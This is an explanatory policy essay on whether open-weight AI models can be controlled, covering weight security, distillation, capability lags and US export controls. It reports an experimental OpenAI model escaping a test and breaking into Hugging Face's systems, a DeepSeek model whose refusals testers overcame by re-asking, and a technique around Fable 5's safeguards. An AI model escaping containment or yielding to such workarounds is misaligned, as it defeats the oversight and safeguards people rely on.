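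IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reported in November that Ofcom had proposed tougher rules for platforms on child abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's global revenue. The 2026 Act has a stricter rule for intimate images of adults. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says platforms must take down an image within 48 hours of a report that someone shared it without consent. Executives can go to prison if their company, without a reasonable excuse, ignores an Ofcom order to remove such an image.

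These duties concern images, but legislators could set similar deadlines for weights. A takedown deadline would help most in the first hours after a leak, when a few websites may hold nearly all the public copies.

Unlike file-sharing sites, companies that rent out servers know who is paying and how much hardware each customer uses, and the largest models need a lot of hardware. The law could require these companies to check customers' identities, keep records and cut off a customer when a court orders it. They would find it harder to tell which model a customer is running, because checksums would miss any weights that the customer had altered or encrypted. Identity checks are therefore more promising than scanning, though neither affects someone who owns a suitable computer or rents one in a country without such rules.

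Laws against harmful use apply whichever copy of a model the offender used. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force a British law that makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A court doesn't need to decide whether the model was hosted, downloaded or altered, and people who use the same model lawfully are unaffected. The Atlantic Council argues more generally that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code".

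These laws usually apply after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable for fraud, where a court can punish the offender, compensate the victim and perhaps deter others. Acting afterwards would be a poor response to an attack that killed thousands of people, particularly if the attacker expected to die in it.

Governments can step in earlier against biological weapons by controlling physical materials. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in a laboratory and start a pandemic, and got an answer. But even an attacker with correct instructions needs laboratory equipment and biological material, which police can seize, so possession law keeps its usual advantages here. Many countries already ban the development and possession of biological weapons. Governments can also license dangerous pathogens and require companies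 that make DNA to order to check what their customers want it for. A cyberattack has no such physical step, so computer system operators have to rely more on their own defences.

Defenders may want the same models that a ban would take away. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities. Many of the companies backing the letter have a business interest in open models, but a recent case supports their argument. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines because hosted models had blocked the work. A law against possessing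 that model would have barred Hugging Face from using it.

According to The Decoder, Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences against it would take years to build even in the best case. Governments would therefore have to start building defences before such a model spread.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats a different danger, that an AI system might seize power, as less worrying. It argues that the best open-weight model is about six months behind the best hosted one, so if the hosted models were safe, there would be about six months to prepare. The same delay would give some warning of other dangers. In six months, software companies could fix many of the flaws that a new model could find, although some customers would be slow to install the fixes. Developing, testing and distributing a new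 vaccine would probably take longer.

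## How long can weights and their abilities be kept from spreading?

A developer with very good security may be able to keep a model's weights private for years, but it can't keep the model's abilities to itself for nearly as long, because other developers can train models that do the same things. In several measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models did about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Protecting weights from theft mainly delays the spread of abilities, but it is still worthwhile, since a thief who published the weights would cut that lag to almost nothing.

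### Guarding the file

Before a model's weights spread, the developer knows which machines it has to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sets out what protecting them would take, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The report focuses on weights because someone who steals them can skip the training, which by one estimate cost Google nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need the model's design, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them.

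The team listed 38 ways to get at weights, such as stealing an employee's password, bribing the employee, or tampering with equipment before delivery. A method made the list if attackers had used it in a real attack, if several experts vouched for uses that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented expected attackers to use it.

The experts then judged how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. From least to most capable, these are amateurs, professional hackers looking for easy targets, criminal gangs and disloyal employees, state agencies on ordinary operations, and leading states that have made the theft a top priority. RAND matched each class with a security level from 1 to 5, so a developer at level 3 should be able to stop a criminal gang but probably not a state that badly wants the file. The experts' judgements are rough because most experts commented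 on only a minority of the methods, they sometimes disagreed significantly, and RAND averaged their scores.

Many of the defences limit how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can read them. Most employees who work with a model never need the file itself, because they can use an interface that returns the model's answers without letting them copy its weights. Special hardware can keep the weights encrypted even while a computer is using them. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, so the developer can't disconnect the machines that run it from the internet.

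The size of the file helps here, because a developer can limit how much data leaves those machines. Suppose it protects a file as big as Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, and caps all outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second:

12.5 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 12.5 million seconds, or about 144 days

Without the cap, the same theft would take three and a half hours on a gigabit connection. Answers to customers are much smaller than the weights. At about 4 bytes per token, a cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to send about 600 people 50 tokens a second each. A service with millions of customers would need a higher cap or many separately capped machines. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, the theft would take a day and a half, so someone would have to notice it quickly. A thief could also quantise the weights first to shrink the file, and a cap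 on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a copy on a hard drive.

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said its new security measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers, roughly the group RAND's level 3 is meant to stop. Outsiders can't easily check how well any developer meets such a standard because, as RAND acknowledges, companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences.

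Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) said that most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels of a similar scale. This is a cautious guess, not the result of an audit. The report also said that companies may be unable to reach the top two levels without government help. If this is right, a state that made stealing weights a priority would have a good chance of succeeding. The weights wouldn't necessarily end up on the internet, since an intelligence service that steals a rival's model may keep it secret.

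Protecting model weights makes sense only while they are secret. RAND left published models out of its study because securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model.

### Training an equal model

Even perfect security for one model's weights wouldn't stop another company from training an equally good model. The company would need chips, data and skilled researchers, but it wouldn't have to steal the original weights, and a law against possessing them wouldn't cover the new model.

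Z.ai, which makes the GLM series of open-weight models, has repeatedly come close to the leading American developers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for how a fairly small model could match them is that Z.ai is very good at its job. The company was founded in 2019, and the first GLM model came out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Guarding other developers' weights can't stop a company from using this kind of experience.

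Matching an old model also gets cheaper over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, training that costs $100 million in computing today would cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four, even if chips became no cheaper.

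One possible example of abilities spreading comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later, close enough that the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

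### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Some of the methods that make training cheaper are public, and developers try to keep others secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights and list 44 ways the insights could leak. Insights are much harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee can accidentally reveal one over dinner or in a conference talk. The experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses like these.

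A limit on outgoing data is useless for keeping training methods from spreading. A page of text describing a new method takes up a few kilobytes, which would pass through the 1-megabit connection in a fraction of a second. An engineer can also remember the method and take it to a new job.

RAND mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people know the whole of any important method. At the lower levels this mostly means good office security. At the top two it could mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow the research they protect, since researchers make progress partly by talking to one another, and a company that used them might lose some of its lead.

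A stolen insight is less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model. But it may be more useful in the long run, because the thief can apply it to every later model.

### Learning from the answers

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights or any secret methods. The developer has to show customers the answers, because that is what they pay for.

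According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send more than 16 million requests to its Claude models. MiniMax sent over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies got around this through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them, and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

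Some of the requests, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, would have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic says they stood out because very similar ones arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. These explanations are valuable for training because they show a model how to work through a problem as well as the answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

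Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, and that other firms had seen the same people on their own services. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the post to argue for limits on chip sales to China. Still, the claims are specific, and a company would take a considerable risk by inventing them.

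Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported that CNN had asked all three companies for comment, and none had responded publicly by the time TechInformed covered the story. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee, and DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on that either.

The dispute resumed in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Researchers described in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said there was no good evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, in a statement that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Ministry of Commerce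 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry added that distillation is common in both countries. This doesn't necessarily contradict its denial, because developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic itself says.

Even if everything in Anthropic's February post is true, it doesn't establish how Moonshot made K3, which came out five months later, or how much the three companies gained. If each of the 16 million answers contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions a developer uses to train a large model from scratch. But developers can get a lot out of a small amount of good material late in training, when they are teaching a model to write code or use tools, and Anthropic says the companies were after these skills. So distillation may well have helped them catch up, but it can't have replaced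 the rest of the work.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 is noticeably weaker at hacking than the best American models. This is possible, since a model can't learn from answers that another model refuses to give. But the weakness is poor evidence of distillation, because a developer with less computing power, or less interest in hacking, might also produce a model that is weaker at it.

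Anthropic says it is getting better at spotting coordinated accounts, is checking customers more carefully, and is sharing what it learns with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. These measures can make distillation harder, but to rule it out, a developer would have to stop selling access to the model and earn nothing from it.

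### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time between the best hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It reflects everything competitors do to catch up, whether they work independently, use leaked ideas or distil other models, but it doesn't show which of these matters most.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the best model as significantly better unless the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

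That test is generous, and the average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That beat GPT-5's score from August 2025 but not the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. On the stricter test, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

Epoch gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public tests. The index also leaves out companies' finished but unreleased models, which may be their best. In addition, a single score for general ability can't show how close an open-weight model is to the leading models in any particular dangerous ability.

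The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one such danger, hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months. The two figures come from different tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

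In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The lag seems to have shortened, at least on these tests. Attacks may also be cheaper by the time an open-weight model can carry them out. At the developers' advertised prices, one long network run cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

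AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The safeguards on those models hardly interfered with the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

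The lag of four to seven months also covers only levels that open-weight models have already reached, so it can't show how long they will take to match a sudden advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 was far behind both models.

Kimi K3 got closer. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, with 41 flaws from the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the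 target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. So K3 could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network, but three months after the April models it had not caught up with them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap had widened since July.

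People who can't afford a server have to wait longer for the same abilities. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A gang with $64 an hour to spend might therefore get an ability several months before someone with a gaming computer.

### What the months are for

If an ability is going to spread anyway, a government can use the delay to reduce the harm it will cause. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an ability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which AI systems people build and share becomes less practical as more developers enter the field, and that it blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

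Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the delay before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models always need enormous computing clusters, which governments can find. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and the cost of making one keeps falling.

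She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear controls have avoided this because bombs have not become easier to make in this way. Even so, enforcing those controls has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

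Toner would use the buffer to help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, build defensive tools with the best hosted models, and stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. She thinks developers could lengthen it by delaying open-weight releases of new abilities, which she supports for limited periods, and researchers could lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. In 2025, she thought researchers could already see that AI would soon help novices make known pathogens, so by her account the buffer for that ability had already begun.

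Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no warning. And she doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control, which is the danger Astral Codex Ten counts on having six months to prepare for.

A buffer also helps only if defenders use it to prepare. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. The US government was still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. There may have been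 good reasons for caution, but defenders can't use a model to prepare until they're allowed access to it.

Delays like this use up the buffer quickly. Suppose a hosted model gains a new hacking ability on 1 January and an open-weight model matches it on 1 July. If officials take two months to decide which defenders may use the hosted model, and a hospital then needs five months to replace its vulnerable equipment, it finishes on 1 August, a month too late. Deciding a month sooner would help the hospital as much as delaying the open-weight model by a month, without controlling anyone's weights.

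Defenders may not be able to keep up even if they start promptly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Delangue's argument fits software that updates automatically, since one fix can protect every user. Papadatos is more convincing about hospitals, which often depend on old equipment they can't easily update.

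Even automatic updates can be too slow. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a fix as soon as its developers post it and work out which flaw it repairs. Finding and fixing flaws early is therefore not enough if the fix waits weeks for release. Software makers can shorten that wait themselves, whether or not the weights spread.

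Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that politicians will do much in advance. He thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but loves reacting, and perhaps overreacting, afterward. He would accept a late response to hacking and even to bioterrorism, because he expects the first AI-assisted attacks to be fairly small and to frighten governments into action. He concedes that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes first.

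Alexander expects the reaction to include a ban on open-weight AI. Such a ban might stop developers from publishing more capable models, but the model behind the attack would already have spread. Hospitals and software companies that had waited the previous six months would then have to prepare while other attackers were using that model.

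## What have export controls on AI models been able to reach?

The US government has twice applied export law to AI models themselves, and both times it could reach only models whose developers had kept the weights private. A January 2025 rule covered private weights and exempted published ones. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide. The next day, a Chinese company released a model that nobody can switch off because it is free to download.

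### A category for secret weights

Export controls forbid passing an item to foreigners without a licence, but they don't forbid having it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new category of controlled items, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose weights the developer hasn't published.

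The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that BIS used computing power as a rough proxy for a model's ability. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips manages 400 trillion operations a second during training, reaching the threshold takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

That is 10,000 chips running for about 290 days, or $139 million at the $2 an hour Hyperstack charged.

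Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. But according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a broad exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

BIS exempted all open-weight models from its controls, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much computing had gone into it. In effect, it accepted that there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. Controls on a closed model would therefore have lapsed once an open-weight model overtook it. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, the controls would have lapsed about half a year after the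 closed model's release.

The rule was never really tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, 2025). The formal repeal came 18 months later, when BIS removed category 4E091 from the regulations on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

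### Why posting a file takes it out of the rules

Published weights would probably have been outside export controls even without the exemption in category 4E091. A general provision, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, excludes unclassified technology or software from the export regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Publicly Available Information*, lists books, open conferences and unrestricted public websites among the ways to publish.

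Excluding published material from export controls makes sense for a textbook. Foreign spies can read it in a library, so requiring a licence to send it abroad would only burden honest people. The exclusion also protects free speech, which was at issue in the encryption court cases.

While category 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer needed a licence or an exception to send secret weights to one engineer in Paris, but not to post the same file on Hugging Face for everyone. Foreigners could then download the file, alter it and pass it on without breaking American export rules.

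BIS could try to add an exception for weights to the provision, which already has exceptions for some encryption software and for ready-to-print gun files. A court might strike down the new exception, though, and Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections.

A new exception would also affect only developers who hadn't yet published. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the file, which would end open release as people now practise it. Thieves and middlemen could still get the weights out of the country, and the control would do little about misuse by Americans.

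### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that on Thursday Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, phoned someone in the Trump administration about ways to get around the model's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

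The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either of Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it had switched off both models for everyone.

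The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. According to the company, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. The law firm Steptoe reports that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the government published no evidence and Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account.

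On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the release the market's response to the directive and say Z.ai advertised the model by promising borderless access. But Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the directive could have influenced only the timing of the release and the advertising.

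GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement for Fable 5. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the US government's evaluators called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but comparable overall to the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Access to the two American models returned in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use them. Ordinary customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested. In late July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. The government never published any of this in the Federal Register, where new rules normally appear.

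The US government soon used its influence over another company. Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House. Steptoe notes that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

### Two models, one letter

One letter from the Commerce Department stopped hundreds of millions of people from using Fable 5, because only Anthropic had working copies and every user depended on its servers. The department could relax the ban in the same way, first for selected partners and later for the public. No comparable order exists for GLM-5.2. Z.ai could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but neither step would affect copies that companies had already downloaded.

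Z.ai differs from Anthropic both in being Chinese and in having released its model's weights, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the release. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 on servers in Beijing, the Commerce Department still couldn't have ordered it to switch the model off, though the Chinese government could have. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a better comparison because OpenAI is American, like Anthropic, but released the model's weights. OpenAI would obey a similar letter, but it could only stop distributing the weights.

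The letter was also imprecise. The government wanted to keep foreigners away from certain hacking abilities, but Anthropic ended up withdrawing the whole model from everyone, including defenders who used it to find flaws in their own software. A ban on foreign nationals alone would have kept out some of the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it would bar most engineers at American AI companies from using their own best models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because citizens and permanent residents are exempt wherever they were born.

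### Is an answer an export?

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this, because when someone in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border.

The department sent an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence, without first consulting the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners from every country. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

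To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the concept of a "deemed export". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology has been "released". BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so according to the essay, it is a stretch to call an answer a release of the model.

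The department could reply that giving someone access to a model is equivalent to releasing it, because they could train another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software, which companies distribute as object code that computers can run but people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. Export rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so the essay argues that it would be odd to treat giving them a model's answers as one because someone might laboriously distill the model.

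Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal theory at least plausible. Export law covers information that someone needs to develop a controlled item, so an answer that helped a foreigner build a hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. But the department restricted all use of the two models, and most of their answers had nothing to do with hacking. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents a broader case for the government, in which export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology and are meant for things like advanced AI models.

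The House of Representatives seems to have doubted that existing export controls covered remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill had not become law as of November.

A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, eight days before Fable 5 returned. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it at once. A large company with government contracts and investors can hardly ignore an order while a court decides whether it is valid, so even a legally doubtful letter can stop a hosted model. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, but a control on weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's ordinary customers.

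### What Washington could do about Chinese models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. American officials therefore had eleven days' notice, but Moonshot was outside their jurisdiction. Their proposals since then have mostly concerned what American companies may do with Chinese models.

The Entity List is a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain things without a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies in 2025, and that this would effectively have banned American companies from accessing their models without a licence. The article probably overstates the effect on published weights. The list restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading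 a Chinese company's free model from Hugging Face doesn't send that company anything. A listing would do more to cut a company such as Moonshot off from American chips and software.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of financial sanctions, and Lawfare reported in September that he still considered them "on the table". Sanctions could stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's hosted service. They would be less useful against downloads of the weights, which are free. The main American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that weights qualify.

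Lawfare also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Of these measures, this one would have the most effect on casual users, who depend on hosts.

Officials also had different reasons for acting. Mark MacCarthy's article in Tech Policy Press describes the threatened restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation. Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this as a complaint about unfair trade, like those about cheap steel. It argues that if customers prefer free models to expensive ones, that is ordinary competition. Even if the complaint is fair, the usual remedy for cheap steel is a duty collected at the border, and a free download has no price and does not pass through customs.

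By mid-October the government had done none of this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. The newsletter described a narrower approach in which American companies make distillation harder, public bodies stop buying Chinese models, and the United States supports its own open-weight models. In November Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, again as a free download.

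The government has also left open-weight models out of its safety reviews. In early June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a system for developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that open-weight models were exempt for now, though they were considering an extension. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the final version also seemed to leave them out, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Tech Brew suggests the administration may want more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones.

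If so, the government is giving up its best opportunity to influence them. It can ask Anthropic to repair or withdraw a hosted model at any time, as it did in June, but a test of an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the file. But including them might not have achieved much, because the reviews are voluntary and a Chinese developer could decline.

As of December 2026, US export law has no category for model weights. China's government could delay the next Chinese model more easily than any other government could. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports in July that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. By October there was a formal proposal for new export controls. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks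 Beijing isn't stopping these transfers now but is making clear that it can.

### Controls at the right points

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. The events of 2026 fit this argument, since Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint for Fable 5, while people could get GLM-5.2 from anyone who had a copy.

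BIS has now turned to chips, another possible chokepoint. The November rule that abolished category 4E091 also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to run about 23 copies of K3 at 32 chips per copy. The rule could therefore restrict a Chinese company that trains models or serves many customers from abroad, but it would not affect a small gang that rents one server.

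BIS's new restrictions on remote access to advanced AI chips also raise legal doubts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and that it had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act.

The main objection to controls on hosted models is that they drive users to models no government can switch off. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt its own AI companies as well as their foreign customers. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect other governments and foreign companies to look for alternatives, the most readily available of which are open Chinese models.

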